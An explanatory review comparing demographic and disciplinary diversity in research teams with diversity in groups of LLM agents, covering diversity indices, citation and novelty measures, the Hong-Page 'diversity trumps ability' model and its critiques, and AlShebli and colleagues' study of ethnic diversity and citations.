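# Demographic and Disciplinary Diversity in Research Teams and in Groups of AI Agents

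## What is compared: research teams, agent groups and the measures used for both

Diversity in a research team is the extent to which its members differ, whether in ethnicity, gender and age or in what they have studied. Researchers who study science have looked for the effects of diversity mostly in publication databases, using author lists to identify teams and later citations to measure how much others used each team's results. The claim that mixed teams do more novel and influential science than uniform ones comes from this work and from older research on business teams and brainstorming. Engineers who build groups of cooperating AI programs have since adopted the claim as a design idea, reasoning that if mixed human teams do better, groups of programs should be mixed too.

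Several studies of AI agent groups draw explicitly on research about human teams. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) states that more diverse groups of collaborators create more novel things, and cites a famous study of scientific papers in support. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) tests this claim on teams of AI agents with assigned ages, genders and ethnicities. *Many Heads Are Better Than One* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models its agents on real scientists. *Beyond Brainstorming* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2025) draws on the same literature, including its warning that diverse teams find it harder to communicate, coordinate and trust one another. How firm the human findings are and how far they apply to AI agents are separate questions,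 but both depend on exactly what researchers have measured.

### Agents, personas and a round of discussion

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. An agent is an LLM that has instructions, a role and often tools, such as a literature search, and can exchange messages with other agents. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, describe an agent by four settings: the underlying model, the prompt or persona, the decoding strategy (the rule for picking each next word from the model's ranked candidates) and the tools. They count a team as heterogeneous if its agents differ in any of these, so the term covers very different kinds of teams.

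A persona is a description of a person written into an agent's instructions. Muralidharan and colleagues built theirs from gender, four age bands, three ethnicities and white- or blue-collar work; others specify a discipline and a career stage. The agents in a same-model team all run on one language model, even if their personas differ, while a mixed-model team combines agents that run on different models. Potter and colleagues describe deploying a single model as the dominant practice, so in most "diverse" agent teams the agents differ only in their instructions.

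In the flat teams of Muralidharan and colleagues, discussion follows a fixed protocol. Three, five or seven agents first answer a question separately, and the program stores their answers in a shared memory. Each agent then receives what the others wrote and may revise its answer. After two to four rounds, the majority of the final answers becomes the team's answer. For example, if three agents start with B, B and D, the agent that answered D receives two arguments for B and may switch. The other two may switch to D instead if the argument for it is better. Only the first answers are independent, because later ones depend partly on what the other agents wrote.

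Agents can't settle an open-ended task, such as proposing a research idea, by majority vote, so their discussion has to end differently. In Chen and colleagues (2025), three agents discuss a topic for four rounds, with access to a search engine for papers. In a fifth round, one of them writes up the discussion as a proposal with a problem statement, hypothesis, method and plan for experiments. Each type of team completes 50 runs on each of 20 topics, producing 1,000 proposals, which is more repetition than any human research group could manage.

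### Which differences count

Demographic diversity means differences in ethnicity, gender or age, and disciplinary diversity means differences in field of training or in the topics of past work. A team can have one without the other. For example, a team of two men and two women who all trained as immunologists is mixed in gender but not in discipline.

The literature uses several names for this distinction. In *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity*, Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2019) contrast demographic diversity with "task-related" diversity, meaning education, experience and expertise, so disciplinary diversity counts as task-related. In *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, Cui and Yasseri (2024) contrast surface-level traits (gender, age, ethnicity) with deep-level ones (personality, thinking style, values). Neither of their lists includes field of training,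 so advice to mix disciplines warrants caution when it is based on the benefits of deep-level diversity.

Databases rarely record these traits. Mejia, Elsamani and Kajikawa (2026), in *Disentangling the collaboration premium*, used a language model to infer each author's region of origin from the name. They avoid the word "ethnicity" because a name indicates only a broad region and its naming customs. This method inevitably misclassifies some authors. Agent studies do not have this problem because the designer assigns the trait in a line of text, but the agents differ only in that text and not in upbringing or schooling.

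### Scoring a team's mix

Most studies reduce a team to one number per trait. One such measure is Gini impurity, G = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …), where p₁ is the share of members in group 1, and so on. It equals the chance that two random draws from the team, with replacement, come from different groups. A team of four split 2 and 2 scores 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5, and one split 3 and 1 scores 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375.

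Shannon entropy, the main alternative, measures the uncertainty about which group a randomly chosen member belongs to. In bits, it is H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …). The 2–2 team scores 1 bit and the 3–1 team 0.81. Bits are hard to picture. Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, recommends converting entropy into an "effective number" of types, the number of equally large groups that would give the same score. With entropy in bits, that number is 2 to the power H.

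| Team of four | Gini impurity | Shannon entropy (bits) | Effective number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 alike | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.375 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 1 and 1 | 0.625 | 1.5 | 2.83 |
| 4 different | 0.75 | 2 | 4 |

In *The preeminence of ethnic diversity in scientific collaboration*, AlShebli, Rahwan and Woon (2018) use Gini impurity to measure the diversity of co-authors by ethnicity, discipline, gender, affiliation and academic age. Mejia and colleagues use entropy. Muralidharan and colleagues use a Gini index to sort their agent teams into high, medium and low diversity.

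Both indices have a maximum that depends on team size. Two people can reach a Gini impurity of at most 0.5 and ten people can reach 0.9, so large teams tend to look more diverse for purely arithmetical reasons. Large teams also collect more citations. A study that doesn't control for the number of authors will therefore find some link between diversity and citations even if team composition has no effect on citations.

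Gini impurity and entropy do not measure how different the categories are from one another. Two physicists with two chemists have a Gini impurity of 0.5, and so do two physicists with two historians. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, separates three properties that a full account of diversity needs. Variety is the number of types present, balance is how evenly members are spread across them, and disparity is how different the types are from one another. In his example, an ecological community of twenty kinds of beetle is less diverse than one with fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. Both indexes combine variety and balance but leave out disparity.

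Rao–Stirling diversity also accounts for how different the types are. It is the sum, over all pairs of types, of the two shares multiplied by the distance between the types. Suppose the distance from physics to chemistry is 0.2 and from physics to history 0.9 (invented figures, on a scale from 0 to 1). Counting each pair in both orders, a team split evenly between physics and chemistry scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and one split evenly between physics and history scores 0.45. If every distance between different types is 1, the result equals Gini impurity.

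The Rao–Stirling score depends on distances that somebody must choose, and Stirling doubts that any single index could weigh the three properties in a uniquely robust way. Van Dam also objects that the score can be the same for sets of industries that use different numbers of occupations. Suppose three industries each employ three occupations. If all three industries share one occupation, they use seven in total, but if each pair shares a different one, they use only six. The pairwise similarities are identical in both cases, so the score is too. One way to avoid the weighting problem is to measure the properties separately, as *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?* does for the mix of disciplines that research draws on.

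### Impact and novelty in published papers

Impact here means how much later work uses a paper, and nearly everyone measures it by citations within a fixed period. AlShebli and colleagues count citations from a paper's first five years. Mejia and colleagues check whether a paper is among the 10% most cited in its field and year. They call this measure "citation visibility" because citations reflect attention, not necessarily quality.

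Novelty is harder to measure. The best-known measure comes from *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013), which analysed 17.9 million papers. The researchers formed every possible pair of works in each paper's reference list and noted the two journals in each pair. They then compared how often each journal pair occurred across all papers of that year with how often it would occur by chance. To estimate the chance figure, they repeatedly shuffled the citation links while keeping the number of citations to and from each paper fixed. A pair's z-score is the difference between the observed and expected counts, in standard deviations. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia*, a conventional match, and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*, which means that papers cited *Tetrahedron* and *Life Sciences* together far less often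 than chance would predict.

Each paper thus has a distribution of z-scores, which Uzzi and colleagues summarize with two figures. The median measures how conventional the paper's journal pairings are overall, and the 10th percentile measures how unusual its least conventional pairings are. A 10th percentile below zero counts as "tail novelty". For example, a paper might have 20 references, 17 to chemistry journals that commonly appear together and three to *Life Sciences*. The references make 190 pairs, of which 17 × 3 = 51, or 27%, join chemistry to *Life Sciences*. If those 51 are the only atypical pairs, the 10th percentile falls below zero while the median stays high. Two *Life Sciences* references would also have been enough (36 pairs, 19%), so a paper can qualify with few unusual references.

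Papers with both a conventional core and tail novelty were the most likely to be "hits", meaning among the 5% most cited over eight years. Of these papers, 9.11% were hits, compared with 2.05% of papers with neither feature. The rate for papers with tail novelty but a less conventional core was 5.33%, barely above the base rate of 5%.

Potter and colleagues cite this study by Uzzi and colleagues for the benefits of diverse collaborators, but it does not quite show them. Uzzi and colleagues compared papers by number of authors, without measuring the mix of any team, and found tail novelty in 36.1% of papers by one author and 49.7% of those by three or more. Crossing disciplines is also not the same as novelty on their measure, since only 40.1% of interdisciplinary journal pairs in the 1990s had negative z-scores. The claim that diverse teams supply the unusual combinations needs separate evidence.

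### Stand-ins for agent output

A new proposal from an agent team has not yet been cited, and its reference list, if it has one, reflects a search tool as much as anyone's reading. Researchers have therefore used two substitutes for measures based on citations and references.

Embedding distance is the distance between two texts after a model turns each into a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The usual version is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows. With only two numbers per text, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are 0.2 apart, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1 apart. The average distance over all pairs in a set of ideas measures how widely the ideas spread.

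*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses this average together with the Vendi score, which applies the effective-number idea to embeddings to estimate how many distinct clusters of meaning a set contains. Five experts compared pairs of proposal sets and judged which set in each pair was more diverse. The Vendi score agreed with the experts in 87% of cases and average distance in 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

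Ten proposals can be far apart from one another and still all be old, so measuring novelty requires measuring their distance from earlier papers, as Su and colleagues do for part of their scoring. Even this distance is only loosely comparable to the journal-pair measure, because it is based on the finished text, while the journal-pair measure is based on the sources a paper combines.

A model judge is a language model used to score the output of other models. In Chen and colleagues (2025), three model reviewers rate each proposal from 1 to 10 on novelty, workability, relevance, specificity and four other qualities. Each reviewer revises its own review over three rounds, and another model merges the results. These scores are used in place of the citations in the human studies, but a citation shows that another researcher decided to use the work, whereas a judge's score is an immediate reaction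 to the text.

Judge models' scores also need to be checked against human ratings. The 2025 check covered 100 proposals, all from agents working alone. The human raters' overall average was 7.40, close to the 7.75 and 7.52 from two judge models. The gap was wider on methodological rigour, where the humans averaged 6.86 and one of the judges averaged 7.83. The comparison between team types rests on the assumption that the judges track human opinion on proposals from group discussions.

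### What difference is supposed to do

Organisational psychologists have two standard accounts of how a group's diversity affects its work. Under the information account, people with different backgrounds know different things and approach problems differently, so a mixed group has more to draw on. Under the social-categorization account, members sort each other into "us" and "them" and trust "them" less, so they communicate and coordinate worse. Steel and colleagues describe the common combination of the two as a "double-edged sword", in which demographic diversity reduces cohesion and helps only to the extent that it brings task-relevant differences.

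If that is right, differences in expertise should be linked to better results than demographic differences are, and on the whole they are. Kilcullen, Bukhari and colleagues (2026), in *The Team Science Readiness Framework for scientific research collaboration*, state flatly that task-related diversity improves team outcomes and demographic diversity does not. Steel and colleagues report that most reviews find a small positive association for task-related diversity, while results for demographic diversity are mixed and, on average, negligible or slightly negative. They also cite a meta-analysis that found this difference between the two kinds of diversity when supervisors rated the teams, but not with objective measures such as patents, except on complex or innovative tasks. Most of the underlying studies come from business, so the results may differ for research teams.

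The two accounts can also interact. *Work group diversity and group performance* (2004) proposed a model in which bias between subgroups disrupts the group's use of its own information, which psychologists call information elaboration. Steel and colleagues illustrate information elaboration with a team improving software that reads websites aloud. One member, who has impaired vision, has found a fault that nobody else knows of. She has to mention it, an engineer has to work out what it implies for the design, and the group has to take up the engineer's suggestion. If she keeps quiet, or the engineer does not take her seriously, the team does not benefit from her knowledge.

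Steel and colleagues also discuss a benefit that needs no special knowledge. People in a visibly mixed group expect disagreement, so they prepare more carefully and notice dissent. In a uniform group, they may assume that everyone agrees.

It is unclear which of these mechanisms could operate among agents. Agents in a same-model team share all their training, so a chemist persona adds no chemistry knowledge that a physicist persona lacks, though it might steer the model towards different parts of what it has learned. Agents in a mixed-model team have different training, which looks closer to the information account. Yang and colleagues argue that two agents that reason in nearly identical ways amount to one source of information.

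An agent has no group loyalties from before the conversation, but models learn from human writing, which is full of them, so a persona might evoke a pattern of "us" and "them". Coordination could also suffer without any social sorting. When Potter and colleagues paired 23 models in 276 combinations, pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated better in simple games but produced less novel writing. This resembles the trade-off attributed to diversity in human teams, but the likely cause they suggest is a shared grasp of words and meanings, which has little to do with trust. The theories also don't settle whether a persona label alone would make other agents examine a claim more carefully, as a visibly different colleague seems to.

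### Why a link with citations need not be causal

Scientists choose their collaborators and tend to work with people like themselves. AlShebli and colleagues found this tendency, called homophily, for ethnicity, gender and affiliation. Mixed teams have therefore formed against the usual pattern, and whatever brought their members together may also increase their citations, a problem called self-selection.

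Comparing average citations can badly mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose a team's mix has no effect on citations. Papers from famous laboratories average 40 citations and papers from other laboratories average 10. Famous laboratories recruit worldwide, so 80% of their papers have mixed teams, against 20% elsewhere. Both kinds of laboratory publish the same number of papers. Mixed teams then average 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 citations and uniform teams average 16, but the whole gap comes from the laboratories.

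Researchers can make comparisons fairer by matching on or adjusting for prestige, seniority, funding and the number of authors. According to *Patterns of diversity in biomedical coauthorships*, estimates without such controls can be inflated or wrong. But researchers can only adjust for what their database contains, and it doesn't record ambition or whether a good idea attracted talented people from several countries.

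Even if a team's mix does affect its citations, the reason might not be better ideas. Authors from different places reach different readers, and a paper that more people see collects more citations. Mejia and colleagues cite earlier work in which this wider audience explained far more of the citation advantage than novelty did. In their own data, 139,560 papers from six research areas, teams of more varied regional origin had more citations among papers on the same topic in all six areas. Across topics the association was weaker, and in four areas it was negative, though not distinguishable from zero. Mixed teams' choice of topics can therefore obscure or even reverse the pattern within each topic. Mejia and colleagues describe these patterns without claiming causation. AlShebli and colleagues, whose title includes the word "preeminence" to describe ethnic diversity, also concede that their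 correlations do not imply causation.

A designer assigns agents to teams and can run the same task with a mixed and a uniform team as often as the budget allows. This makes agent studies proper experiments, unlike citation studies, but a poorly chosen comparison can still make their results misleading. In one test, Yang and colleagues compared a mixture of three models with the average of the three models run separately. A mixture can beat that average merely because one of its members is strong, and a user who could pick that model alone might not need the other two.

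## The Hong-Page model: varied problem solvers against the best ones

Hong and Page (2004) argued in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that it can be a mistake for an organisation to hire the best individuals and ignore how they differ from one another. They imagine an employer who tests 1,000 applicants, all of them capable, with scores between 60% and 90%. The employer can hire the 20 highest scorers or 20 people at random, and Hong and Page give conditions under which the random 20 solve problems better. Advocates of mixed human teams and designers of AI agent teams both cite this argument.

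Hong and Page's agents are short search rules in a computer program, and no people took part in the work. The rules are unrelated to language models, so "solvers" is a less confusing name for them.

### A search on a small ring

Hong and Page represent the possible solutions to a problem as 2,000 points around a ring, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A solver is an ordered list of three different step sizes. The solver (1, 4, 11), for example, checks the point 1 step ahead, then 4 ahead, then 11, and moves whenever it finds a higher value. After a move it continues with the next number in its list, and it stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value. A solver's ability is the average value of its stopping points over all possible starting points.

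Groups search in turn. One solver goes on until it is stuck, the next starts from that point, and so on around the group until no member can find an improvement. A ring of 12 points with invented values is enough to follow a whole search:

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 73 | 21 | 47 | 15 | 58 | 40 | 18 | 81 | 29 | 35 | 66 | 94 |

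Solver A has the steps (1, 3), solver B has (2, 5), and the search starts at point 2, worth 21. A moves one point ahead to point 3, worth 47. Its steps now lead to points 4 and 6, which are both lower, so A is stuck. B takes over and moves two points ahead to point 5, worth 58, where it gets stuck too. A can then move three points ahead to point 8, worth 81. From there A's steps lead to points 9 and 11 and B's lead to 10 and 1, all of them lower, so the group stops at 81. It misses the best point, 12, which a solver with a step of 4 would have reached.

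Starting alone from point 2, A would have stopped at 47 and B would not have moved. A second copy of A would have added nothing. Page, in *Making the Difference*, calls this kind of gain superadditivity, meaning that tools used together can achieve more than the sum of their separate contributions.

### Ten random solvers against the ten best

With step sizes from 1 to 12, there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers. Hong and Page ranked them all and compared the ten best with ten random ones. The solvers differed little in ability. In one typical run, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. The ten best averaged 87.1 individually and the ten random ones 85.6, but the random solvers scored higher as a group, with 94.7 against 93.2.

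Hong and Page measured how much two solvers differ by the share of positions at which their lists disagree. The "difference" in the table below is this share averaged over all pairs in the group. The results are averages over 50 trials.

| Setting | Best group: score | Random group: score | Best group: difference | Random group: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 solvers, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 71% | 91% |
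| 20 solvers, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 solvers, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 74% | 94% |

The random group won in every setting, though by less than one point when the groups had 20 members. The pool of solvers is fixed, so a larger "best" group includes lower-ranked solvers and is more varied. Hong and Page found the same pattern on rings of 200 to 10,000 points and with lists of two to seven steps.

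The best solvers resemble one another because they all suit the same ring. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) lists the nine best solvers on one ring, all of which use steps 4 and 12. Solvers with the same steps tend to get stuck in the same places. When Grim and colleagues repeated the simulation on 1,000 random rings with groups of nine, the best group averaged 92.53 and the random group 94.82. The random group did better 97.6% of the time, so the simulation result itself is not in doubt.

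### The theorem and its conditions

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which they offered as the logic behind the simulation. It rests on these conditions:

- **Solvers do no harm.** A search never ends at a worse solution than it started from, and a solver that has stopped stays put if it searches again.
- **The problem is difficult.** No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
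- **The pool is diverse.** At every solution except the best one, at least one solver in the pool can move on.
- **There is a single best solver.** No other solver ties with it.
- **Groups stop only when everyone is stuck.** How the members cooperate does not otherwise matter.
- **Selection is random, with repeats.** Every type of solver has some chance of being picked, and the same type can be picked many times.

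According to the theorem, with probability one there are two numbers, N₁ and a larger N, such that N₁ random solvers do better together than the N₁ individually best solvers out of N random ones.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson explains the proof with a die in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (*Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, 2014). Suppose the pool has six types of solver, one for each face, and type 1 is the best. Fifty throws give a random group of 50. The chance that this group lacks a given type is (5/6)⁵⁰, or about 0.0001, so it almost certainly contains all six. By the diversity condition, a group with all six types always reaches the best solution. In 10,000 throws, about 1,667 come up 1, so the best 50 solvers are all copies of type 1. Fifty copies do no better than one, and by the difficulty condition a single solver sometimes fails to find the best solution.

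Hong and Page acknowledge that the best group consists of identical solvers only because they simplified the theorem to a finite set of solutions. In their more general version, the best solvers are merely similar.

### Thompson's criticism and the replies

In 2004 Hong and Page summed up their result as "diversity trumps ability", and Page used the phrase as the theorem's name in his book *The Difference* (2007), where he wrote that the claim is true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true". He advised employers choosing two hundred people from thousands not simply to take the top scorers, provided that all the candidates are smart. Grim and colleagues note that Hong and Page's work was used to support a diversity requirement at the University of California, Los Angeles, and appeared in a brief to the US Supreme Court.

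Thompson argued that the theorem cannot support the conclusions drawn from it. Without the probability, it compares a group that includes every solver with copies of the best one, and she finds it unsurprising that the full group does better. It also requires an employer who can clone applicants, since the groups in the proof are far larger than the pool. She notes that ten copies of an algorithm sent to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times, while ten people probably would not.

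She also found an error in the theorem. Her counterexample has four solutions worth 1, 2, 2 and 3. The best solver gets stuck at both solutions worth 2, and the other two solvers can only move between them, so they satisfy the diversity condition without finding a better one. The theorem holds if no two solutions have the same value. Grim and colleagues regard this as a minor correction and point out that Page's book already included an assumption sufficient to fix it.

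Her objection to the link between the theorem and the simulation is harder to dismiss. On a ring of 2,000 points, every solver gets stuck at the second-highest point unless the highest lies within 20 steps ahead of it, which happens about 1% of the time. The simulation therefore almost always violates the theorem's diversity condition, so the theorem can't explain the simulation's result. Grim and colleagues concede that the simulation relaxes the theorem's strict conditions, and treat the simulation as the main evidence.

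Thompson attributed the simulation's result to randomness. Programmers have long known that random choices can improve an algorithm. To test her explanation, she built groups that had the maximum score on Hong and Page's measure of difference. They did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She reasoned that these groups should have done better if difference were the cause.

The weakness of this test is its measure, which compares lists position by position. The lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different although they contain the same steps, and ten solvers could reach the maximum score while using only ten of the 20 step sizes. Thompson printed the lists from one of her own runs. The gap in scores was modest, with 120 for the ten best solvers and 131 for a random ten, out of a possible 135. But the best solvers used only 10 different step sizes, while the random ones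 used 19.

Grim and colleagues call this property coverage. They built groups, without randomness, to cover as many step sizes as possible, and these clearly beat random groups. This is good evidence that variety of method explains the simulation's result. Singer defended the same conclusion in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) and added that the dispute shows a need for clearer ways to measure diversity.

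Another reply, Kuehn's *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant", though it finds value in her discussion of randomization. That verdict is too harsh, because she fairly describes the theorem as little more than its own assumptions. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) takes her point further with a rival theorem that drops the clones and the random selection, and under its assumptions ability beats diversity. Since the theorems on both sides follow from their assumptions, their usefulness depends on how closely those assumptions resemble a real team and a real problem.

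### When the best solvers win

In the original simulation, neighbouring points have unrelated values and each new ring is a fresh draw, so doing well on one ring does not predict success on the next. Across 100 random rings, Grim and colleagues found every step size from 1 to 12 at roughly similar rates among the best solvers, which means the "best" solvers were just the luckiest. They argue that an expert should also do well on related questions. For example, someone who judges the fuel economy of this year's cars well should be able to judge next year's.

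To give the problems some structure, they assigned random values only to scattered points, whose average spacing is the smoothing factor, and drew straight lines between them. On smoothed rings, some steps work almost everywhere. A step of 1 climbs any slope, and a step of 12, the longest available, gives the best chance of jumping over a valley. At a smoothing factor of 6, each of these steps appeared in more than 99% of the best solvers' lists. Success on one ring predicted success on another of the same smoothness, so the best solvers could reasonably be called experts.

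Above a smoothing factor of 4, the best solvers also won as a group. Their lead was small. At a factor of 6 they averaged 0.760 against 0.756 for the random group, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the random group had led by about two points in 100 on fully random rings. The model thus gives neither kind of group a large advantage, and several details of the set-up decide which comes out ahead:

- **More methods to choose from favour random groups.** At a smoothing factor of 8, the best group wins with steps up to 12 and loses with steps up to 24. As a rough rule, random groups lead again once the longest step is about three times the smoothing factor.
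- **Simultaneous search favours random groups.** Hong and Page reported that it made no difference whether solvers searched in turn or all at once. Grim and colleagues found a large difference when all members search from the same point and the group moves to the best result.
- **Small groups favour the best solvers.** Among groups of three, six and nine, the best solvers had the greatest advantage in groups of three.

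Groups that combined expert and random solvers often beat both pure types, so a mix suits a research team better than either extreme. But *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated and analysed Hong and Page's models and concluded that they cannot provide reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. That conclusion is sensible, because the winner changes easily with the models' settings.

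### Methods, competence and recognizing a better answer

The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson compares choosing a team of problem solvers to choosing a relay team, where a coach should obviously pick the fastest runners. In his view, Hong and Page's results show that "choose the best individuals" is not true by definition for every kind of team. That is a real finding, but it is a much weaker claim than the slogan "diversity trumps ability."

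The solvers differ only in method and have no gender, age or ethnicity. Hong and Page separate this "functional" diversity from "identity" diversity. They find it plausible that identity shapes how people approach problems, but warn that groups with mixed identities often have more conflict and less trust. In a later passage that Steel and colleagues quote, Page wrote that cognitive diversity must be "germane to the task" to help. An argument from this model for demographically mixed research teams therefore needs separate evidence that members' backgrounds give them different and useful methods for the problem. Grim and colleagues likewise argue that the original model gives no more support to the claim that gender-mixed teams increase scientific discovery than the smoothed rings give to the opposite claim.

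A same-model team of AI agents comes closer to Thompson's clones than any human team could. In *When Agents Disagree*, which starts from Hong and Page's claim, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) gave 42 tasks to three copies of one model, with no personas. Three independent model judges returned 756 verdicts on the answers, all of them ties, though one judge called nearly everything a tie, so its verdicts mean little. A persona would count as a different list of steps only if it changed how the model works on a problem, not just its tone.

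Competence matters too. On Hong and Page's ring, the worst solver scored only three points below the best, so choosing a group at random sacrificed little ability. Random choice sacrifices more when the gap is wide. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 study, teams of junior personas did not beat a single agent.

The solvers also know the exact value of every point they check, and a group never leaves a better point for a worse one. Researchers and language models can rarely determine the value of an idea so easily. Hong and Page acknowledge that their model ignores communication and learning.

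Maryanskyy and colleagues turn this assumption into a formula. Let M be the average quality of the team's answers, O the expected quality of its best answer, and s the skill of whoever chooses among them, from 0 for a random choice to 1 for a perfect one. The team's expected result is sO + (1 − s)M. If the best single model scores B, the mixed team beats it only when s is greater than (B − M)/(O − M). For example, if M = 70, B = 80 and O = 85, the chooser needs a skill above 10/15, or about 0.67.

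In one experiment, a mixed-model team had a win rate of 0.81 against a single model when a panel of judges picked the team's best answer, but only 0.50 when its members voted. The first figure was inflated because the same judges picked the answers and scored the results; independent judges put it at 0.61. Replacing one strong member with a weaker model raised the win rate further, much as Hong and Page's slogan would predict, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

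Agents that have to settle on an answer by discussion do worse than the ring model suggests. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), four different models discussed benchmark questions for four rounds and then voted. The teams fell between 6.3% and 41.1% short of their best member, even when told which agent had the most expertise on the question. The agents tended to compromise between expert and non-expert views, and the loss grew with team size. On the ring, this would be like moving from a point worth 81 to one worth 60 because more members preferred it. Human teams reliably match their expert's performance once they know who the expert is, according to earlier research the paper cites.

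## Ethnic diversity, novelty and citations

The solvers in Hong and Page's model have no ethnicity, so the model can't show whether ethnically mixed research teams do better work. AlShebli and colleagues studied this question using 1,045,401 papers with at least two authors from the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of scholarly work. The papers covered 24 subfields in eight main fields. A program inferred each author's ethnicity from their name. The researchers scored each team's diversity in ethnicity, gender, discipline, academic age and affiliation, and compared the scores with the paper's citations.

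They also scored individual scientists on the ethnic mix of all their co-authors. The two scores can differ, since a paper by a Chinese and a Nigerian scientist is mixed even if each of them otherwise works only with compatriots. Citations were more closely linked to a paper's ethnic mix than to the mix of each scientist's co-authors.

### What a correlation across 24 subfields can show

Across subfields, AlShebli and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between average ethnic diversity and average citations, the highest for any of the five traits. When they measured diversity among each scientist's collaborators instead, the correlation was 0.55. They wrote that average ethnic diversity alone could "largely predict scientific impact".

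That claim is too strong, because each of the 24 data points is a whole subfield. With so few points, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.53 to 0.90. A bigger problem is that subfields differ in many ways besides their ethnic mix. For example, papers tend to collect more citations in subfields where reference lists are long. If those subfields also recruit more people from abroad, ethnic diversity and citations will be correlated across subfields even if mixed teams are cited no more than uniform teams working on the same subject.

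Correlations also tend to be stronger between averages than between individual cases. In space research, Mejia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 between regional-origin diversity and citations across individual papers, and 0.62 across countries' averages. Mishra and colleagues, in *Patterns of diversity in biomedical coauthorships*, found correlations between 0.48 and about 0.7 for their diversity measures when they averaged papers by year and number of authors. In the same data, ethnic diversity was negatively associated with impact once they adjusted for other differences between papers.

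AlShebli and colleagues also ran regressions on single papers in each of the eight main fields, adjusting for university ranking, the authors' earlier citations, the year and the number of authors. Ethnic diversity was the only trait with a positive and significant coefficient in every field. The coefficients ranged from 3.00 to 8.04, so a team split evenly between two ethnic groups (a Gini score of 0.5) would collect about 1.5 to 4 more citations in five years than a uniform team. The coefficients for discipline were significant in only five fields, where they ranged from 15.08 to 31.35. The "preeminence" of ethnic diversity in these regressions therefore refers to the consistency of its link with citations, not the size. Teams may vary less in discipline than in ethnicity, which would allow discipline to have a large coefficient but a weak overall correlation.

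### Shuffling the ethnicities

To find out what teams would look like if nobody took ethnicity into account, AlShebli and colleagues grouped papers by subfield, year and number of authors, then randomly shuffled the authors' ethnicity labels within each group. For example, if one paper has two authors with Chinese names and another has two with English names, each paper might have one Chinese and one English label after the shuffle. Every paper keeps its citations and its authors' genders, affiliations and academic ages.

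AlShebli and colleagues detected homophily by comparing real teams with shuffled ones. Real teams were more uniform in ethnicity, gender and affiliation, each tested in a separate shuffle. They were more varied in academic age, probably because students publish with their supervisors. Only ethnic homophily increased over time, as the ethnic diversity of scientists grew more than that of their teams.

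AlShebli and colleagues split the real papers at the median ethnic diversity and found that the more diverse half collected more citations, regardless of the year or the number of authors. This gap almost disappeared in the shuffled data, which they took as a sign that ethnic diversity was responsible for the gap.

The test rules out the explanation that large teams are simply both more mixed and more cited. The shuffle preserves subfield, year and team size, so in that case the gap would have survived. But the test can't rule out another cause if the shuffle also breaks its link to the ethnic mix. In the invented example of the famous laboratories, shuffling the labels would spread ethnicities evenly between famous and ordinary laboratories, and the citation gap would vanish even though diversity had no effect.

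### Coarsened exact matching

AlShebli and colleagues therefore turned to coarsened exact matching, a method for making two groups comparable before comparing their results. It works in four steps:

1. Choose the groups. Here, papers in the top 10% for ethnic diversity are the "treated" group and papers in the bottom 10% are the controls.
2. Sort every trait that might distort the comparison into bands, such as universities ranked 1–50 and 51–100. AlShebli and colleagues matched papers on year, number of authors, field, the authors' earlier citations and university ranking.
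3. Put papers that share a band on every trait into the same cell, and discard any cell without both treated and control papers.
4. Compare the average citations of the papers that remain, usually with weights that spread both groups over the cells in the same way.

The method matches on bands of values because matching on exact values would leave hardly any pairs. In the famous-laboratory example, matching on type of laboratory would compare 40 citations with 40 and 10 with 10, and the false gap would disappear.

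Some of the distortion remains if the bands of university rank are wide. Suppose one band covers universities ranked 1 to 100, and papers average 40 citations in the top half of the band and 20 in the bottom half. If 75% of the mixed teams and 25% of the uniform teams are in the top half, mixed teams average 35 citations and uniform teams 25, even if diversity has no effect.

AlShebli and colleagues repeated the comparison with less and less extreme groups, for papers and for scientists:

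| Groups compared | Gain in citations, papers | Gain in citations, scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% and bottom 10% | 10.63% | 47.67% |
| Top 20% and bottom 20% | 10.22% | 43.54% |
| Top 30% and bottom 30% | 4.93% | 28.75% |
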